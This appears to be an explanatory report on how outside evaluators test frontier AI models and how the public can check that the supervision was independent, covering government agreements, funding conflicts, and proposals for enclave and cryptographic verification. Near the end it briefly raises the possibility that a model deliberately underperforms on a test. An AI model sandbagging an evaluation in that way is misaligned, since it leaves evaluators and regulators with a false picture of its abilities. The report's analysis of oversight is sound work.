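The US government tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), adding to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the companies will supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none, and that staff from across the government can test them in classified environments.

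*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that TRAINS, a multi-agency group overseen by CAISI, does the testing and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it might do after a bad result. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not blocking releases at the time, although their reviews could influence how and when a model came out.

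The White House was then considering an order that would have required developers to get approval before releasing a model. The executive order of June 2026 instead called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

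The Commerce Department used a different power on June 12. It invoked export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

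The case for this view is that developers now have good reason to seek the government's agreement before a launch, even though participation is voluntary under the order. Refusing a request is risky if the same government can take the product off the market. The case against is that no rule requires permission, and officials' other powers do not turn a voluntary review into a licence. "Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on the few companies with the most capable models, but not the law. An ordinary licensing system would also have published conditions and usually a way to appeal, and the federal framework has no published conditions.

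Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on August 4 that the White House planned to share details of the framework only with a select group of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others had met officials that day to discuss it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. The meeting did not end the confusion for those who weren't there. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

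The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to who must submit a model, how long a review lasts, what happens after a bad result or how a company can object. Without that information, a smaller developer can't plan for a review, and the public can't tell whether the government treats competitors alike.

### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

In September 2026, President Trump met the leaders of major AI companies and presented a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR reports that it signalled that there would be no regulation for now. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' abilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

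This pledge goes further than the July 2023 commitments, which concerned red teaming of models, because it also covers a company's practices. But it is equally voluntary, and each company can decide what counts as keeping it. OpenAI, for example, counted its four November agreements as fulfilling the accord, despite their narrow scope.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois has gone part of the way by requiring audits. One practical difficulty, according to Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, is that people with enough expertise to evaluate frontier models have usually had dealings with the companies that build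 them. A legal duty to hire outsiders would immediately increase demand for these few experts, but training more would take years.

A federal law could settle many of these points, and Anthropic has drafted one. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

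The advantage of this approach is that a court would hear both sides and apply a known standard, neither of which the current federal framework guarantees. But the standard is very hard to meet, because pre-deployment tests mostly show what a model can do, and a dangerous ability does not prove imminent harm. Even OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability would probably not have been enough on its own.

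Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, which gave them another reason to worry. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The wording matters for outside testing because the only American mandate for independent audits is a state law. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Neither Anthropic's text nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, is binding unless Congress passes it.

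### The United Kingdom

UK AISI still depends on voluntary agreements, so Anthropic broke no rule when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill that month. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead proposed an international "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out the proposal, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants such principles to come before any British bill.

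## How outsiders can check that supervision was independent

Burnham's compact, the White House accord and the Illinois law all call for independent checks. Outsiders can't watch these checks or read the contracts for them, so they must rely on what the developer, the evaluator and occasionally a government choose to publish.

To check that a test was independently supervised, outsiders need separate evidence for each of five things: that the supervisor existed, had the stated access, chose its own methods, was free to publish, and did not depend on a good result.

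| Part of the claim | Evidence that would show it | What was public in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor existed | Its name, and its own confirmation that it did the work | Usually both at OpenAI and Anthropic; Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| It had the access stated | Dates, the exact checkpoint and access records, confirmed by both sides | Dates and type of access for some tests, but not the records |
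| It chose its own methods | A test plan dated before the work began, and a list of changes the developer requested | Descriptions of methods, but seldom a dated plan |
| It was free to publish | The full contract, and a note wherever the developer removed something | Excerpts and companies' summaries of their terms; some notes on redactions |
| It did not depend on a good result | Income from each developer, other business with it, and staff members' financial and personal ties | General policies, and donor lists of varying detail |

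### Existence, access, methods and publication

The earliest tests of GPT-4 and Claude show why the parts need separate answers. ARC Evals, the team that became METR, tested both models, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations and rejects the word "audit". The team worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform a release decision.

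A reader can often confirm that a test took place by comparing the developer's system card with the evaluator's website. METR, for example, lists its reviews and pre-deployment tests by date. Unreported tests are harder to find. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, when the test will happen and what the model can do, and they refer to the project by a codename. This protects unreleased products, but it also means that outsiders can't count the tests that evaluators started, so they can't tell whether the published ones are a favourable selection.

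Evidence of access is best when the developer and the evaluator describe it separately, because readers can then compare the accounts. For example, OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for the testing of o3 and o4-mini, which readers could notice only because both published a figure. Even two matching accounts are weaker evidence than a record of what the evaluator opened and when. Charnock and colleagues observe that the information developers give evaluators is often unverifiable, so an evaluator can describe its access honestly and still be wrong about what it received.

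In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR tries to indicate each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, so that readers can see where they have to rely on METR. Anthropic's report relied heavily on such evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how the company used its own models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the report, so readers can't judge whether the omissions were necessary.

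To check that an evaluator chose its own methods, an outsider would need to compare its original plan with the finished report. Developers do have a legitimate role in correcting an evaluator's factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues would give them a structured opportunity to do so without letting them influence the conclusions. If evaluators published those corrections, readers could see whether a company had corrected only factual errors.

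Freedom to publish is hard to confirm because a developer that can block a report has no reason to block a flattering one. The contract would show whether the developer has that power, but outsiders rarely see it. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the company's consent, according to The Indian Express. Without the contract, the next best evidence is a published finding that embarrassed the developer, such as METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating. That is good evidence about one finding, but an evaluator may have held back others to protect its access. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know such access "comes at a cost".

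### Who pays the evaluators

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Evaluators have responded in different ways, but none has fully avoided the problem.

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. For comparison, the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors, committed about $38 million to METR and the RAND Corporation together in October 2024, according to RAND (2024).

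An evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, needs very generous donors because it competes with the developers for staff. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. People who can assess those arguments might otherwise work at a frontier laboratory, which makes them expensive to hire.

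METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of companies' models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they support its general work. The amounts can be substantial, as they were for the Hugging Face investigation. A company can't easily use them to secure a particular conclusion, but it can stop supplying them. Readers could better judge this dependence if METR published the yearly value of the tokens it receives from each developer.

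Donors can also create conflicts of interest. METR names UK AISI among its funders, and UK AISI has asked METR to review its cyber incident of July 2026. METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Neither arrangement is improper, and METR promises to disclose in the report concerned any conflict it can't remove. Outsiders can test that promise by checking whether METR's review of UK AISI discloses the funding.

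In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should model themselves on established industries and that clients should generally pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in evaluating that developer.

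Rules such as a ban on outcome-based fees prevent a client from rewarding a single favourable report, but the evaluator can still hope for another contract. An evaluator can afford to lose a developer that provides a twentieth of its income, but probably not one that provides half. Outsiders therefore need to know what share of an evaluator's income comes from each developer.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves much larger sums. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This money is for building up a field, so it is not directly comparable with METR's donations or a fee for one test. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the work. Anthropic admitted when it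 announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not depend on the company financially. The rule is hard to apply here. Anthropic's payments may hardly matter to a firm as large as Accenture, but they could matter a great deal to Faculty, the Accenture business doing the evaluation, and to the managers whose careers depend on it. The relevant figure is therefore Faculty's income from Anthropic.

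Most evaluators could publish far more about their funding than they do. Epoch AI, a research group, has a *Support us* page that lists every donation of $70,000 or more by donor, date and amount. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave it $22,732,096 for general support in October 2026 and $600,000 for computing in July. Outsiders can therefore see how much Epoch AI depends on one foundation. METR's funding page names many donors but doesn't list an amount for each.

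### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

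The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in the new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

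Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The new system also led plants to reduce their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

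The trial is strong evidence that auditors can mislead the public on a large scale when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It does not show that AI evaluators mislead anyone, and the gap between 7% and 59% should not be applied to safety tests. Apollo and METR have both published findings unfavorable to developers.

The trial's remedy is also harder to apply to AI. An inspector can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but a second team repeating an AI test needs the same checkpoint and enough computing power, and the two teams may still disagree about how to interpret the score. Developers could make repeat tests possible by keeping old checkpoints available. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access of this kind, partly to make it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

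Assigning auditors at random would also be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and enough auditors who could all take the same measurements. There are only a few frontier developers, and an expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in deception. The law also required Gujarat's plants to have an audit, whereas most AI developers can still refuse one.

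In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their accuracy was checked, all at the same time, so their main comparison can't isolate the effect of central payment. A fund that pays AI evaluators but lets each developer choose among them would copy only part of what worked there.

### Pooled funding, accreditation and an auditor of auditors

In a pooled fund, developers would pay a common body, which would then pay the evaluators, so an evaluator could publish a harsh report without losing its fee. But if contributions are voluntary, the largest developers can threaten to withdraw, and if they appoint the fund's managers, they regain much of the influence they gave up. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing. New York will use one to pay for its new AI office, though not for evaluators. If the government funds evaluators instead,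 ministers may favour a domestic company or cut the budget of an inconvenient evaluator.

Pooled funding also doesn't change the developer's control over access. The Hugging Face investigators took no fee but still felt pressure to protect their future access. An evaluator needs both a salary that is independent of the developer and a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

Accreditation would help outsiders check an evaluator's competence, which few of them can judge for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several grades of certificate and endorsements for particular specialities, which could confirm, for example, that a team testing biological risks had the relevant expertise. But a certificate covers an organisation in general, so it can't show that the organisation had enough time, or kept its independence, in a particular test. Established evaluators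 might also write the criteria around their own methods and keep newcomers out, at a time when the field has too few people.

Someone would have to enforce the standards. Brundage and colleagues envision an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revise its rules as fast as the private sector changes, with the government giving final approval to its standards. It could punish a poor audit even when the developer was happy with it. To do this properly, it would need access to evaluators' confidential files, including what a developer removed from a report, and so would probably need legal powers. It would also need staff who understand frontier models, but most people who do already work for the organisations it would supervise. California's registry will give a state agency some of this authority from 2029, but only over audits of compliance with state law.

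Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers could pay for regular public assessments of the number and quality of evaluators' audits. This would need no new law. Staufer and colleagues did similar work when they scored 20 published reports. However, an assessor working from public documents can find a missing disclosure but usually not a false one.

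Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships and add waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, though, and if the only team with access has one, readers can't choose another team. Waiting periods would delay METR in hiring from the laboratories just when it needs people who understand the newest training methods.

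### The charge that evaluators share a circle

Besides money, close ties to a company or movement could bias an evaluator. Critics have accused some evaluators, including individuals at METR, of having such ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would police, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members are especially worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

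The charge rests partly on specific relationships. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined the same investigation from Redwood Research, now appears on METR's staff list. The outside investigation therefore drew on two organisations that were closer than they appeared.

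METR replied that it takes no money from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier laboratory are well suited to evaluate its models. The timing is a good defence of the August report, but not of METR's later work at OpenAI, which the two organisations agreed to in November, when Christiano was already on the board. If the same investigator takes part in that work, METR should disclose the marriage in its report.

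The accusation combines two opposing biases. Someone who shares a movement's fears about AI might exaggerate a danger, while someone with friends or relatives at a developer might play it down. The published record contains little sign of routine exaggeration. METR has published reassuring results on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo has done so on Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is more direct evidence of pressure towards leniency in what the Hugging Face investigators admitted about their drafting.

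Neither point rules out a shared blind spot. People who have read the same work and fear the same disasters may all overlook a danger that a bank examiner or hospital safety inspector would notice. The obvious remedy is to bring in people from elsewhere. Curi mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen as one of many firms that already evaluate AI for clients, but such firms have commercial interests. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. The reviewers would then be more distant from the developers, but also in fierce competition with them. Two teams with different backgrounds and funders would be more convincing than either alone, provided both can examine the same model.

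### How a secure enclave could prove that a test took place

Some of the evidence outsiders lack could come from computers instead of people. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine. It could let a developer keep its model private and an evaluator keep its questions private while a test runs. The procedure would go roughly like this:

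1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip calculates a hash of it, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature. They then know that a genuine chip is running the agreed program.
4. The developer sends the model in encrypted form and the evaluator sends the questions in the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
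5. The program runs the test and releases the score, with signed fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program.
6. An outsider checks the signature and compares the model's fingerprint with one the developer has published for the released version.

Outsiders gain most from the last step, which depends on the developer's cooperation. If the developer never publishes a fingerprint, the signed result proves only that some model got the score. Even with a published fingerprint, outsiders can't confirm that customers receive the same model unless the computers that serve them also produce signed statements.

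Relying on an enclave also means trusting the chip and its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial enclaves, in some cases by tampering with the hardware. The developer may own the building where the chip is, which could give it the access to do the same. Inspections or a neutral data centre would reduce the risk, but would bring back some of the human supervision that the technology was meant to replace.

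### How a cryptographic proof would work

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used. It relies on mathematics, so an outsider doesn't have to trust a chip.

The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, which, like a fingerprint, identifies the model's weights without revealing them. The developer then can't substitute another model without being caught. The evaluator supplies the questions, and the developer runs the model on them and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave the answers. Anyone can check the proof with an ordinary computer and then score the answers. A more elaborate version can keep the answers hidden and prove only the score.

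Most of the computation goes into producing the proof, which takes far more than running the model. In 2024, "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reported that one complete calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters could be proved in under 15 minutes. But an agent working on a single long task may need many thousands of such calculations, so proving the results of tests such as METR's, in which agents use tools for hours, is much harder than proving the results of a list of biology questions.

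### What the pilots achieved

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, worked with Anthropic and UK AISI on a pilot of enclave testing. It showed that the two sides could run an evaluation without giving each other their private material. But such trials had used only small models, and Charnock and colleagues point out that everyone involved still had to be online at the same time. They think these privacy tools must become less burdensome, and more efficient on large calculations, before developers can rely on them at scale.

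In another project from 2024, Tobin South and colleagues used zero-knowledge proofs to show that several models with private weights had achieved stated scores on public test data. The method worked on ordinary neural networks, though larger models required more computation. Google's AILuminate pilot addressed the evaluator's side of the problem. These results are encouraging for the privacy of tests, but none gave the public proof that a particular frontier model had taken a particular test for dangerous abilities before its release.

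Even a perfect secure enclave or cryptographic proof would support only a small part of the claim that supervision was independent. Outsiders could use it to confirm which model was tested, on which questions, and with what score. They would need other evidence to judge whether the questions were any good, whether the model deliberately underperformed, or whether the developer had run the test ten times and published the best result. They would also need it to find out who paid the evaluator, who watched the run, and whether anyone was free to criticise the release.

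A much simpler cryptographic tool could help with some of those gaps now. Before a test begins, an evaluator could publish a hash of its test plan, which reveals nothing about the plan. When the report came out, the evaluator would publish the plan, and anyone could confirm that its hash matched the earlier one. If part of the plan had to stay secret, an accreditation body could make the comparison instead. The evaluator would also have to account for every hash it published, because otherwise it could register several plans and reveal only the most convenient one. If no report followed a hash, outsiders would know that a test may have started and never been made public.
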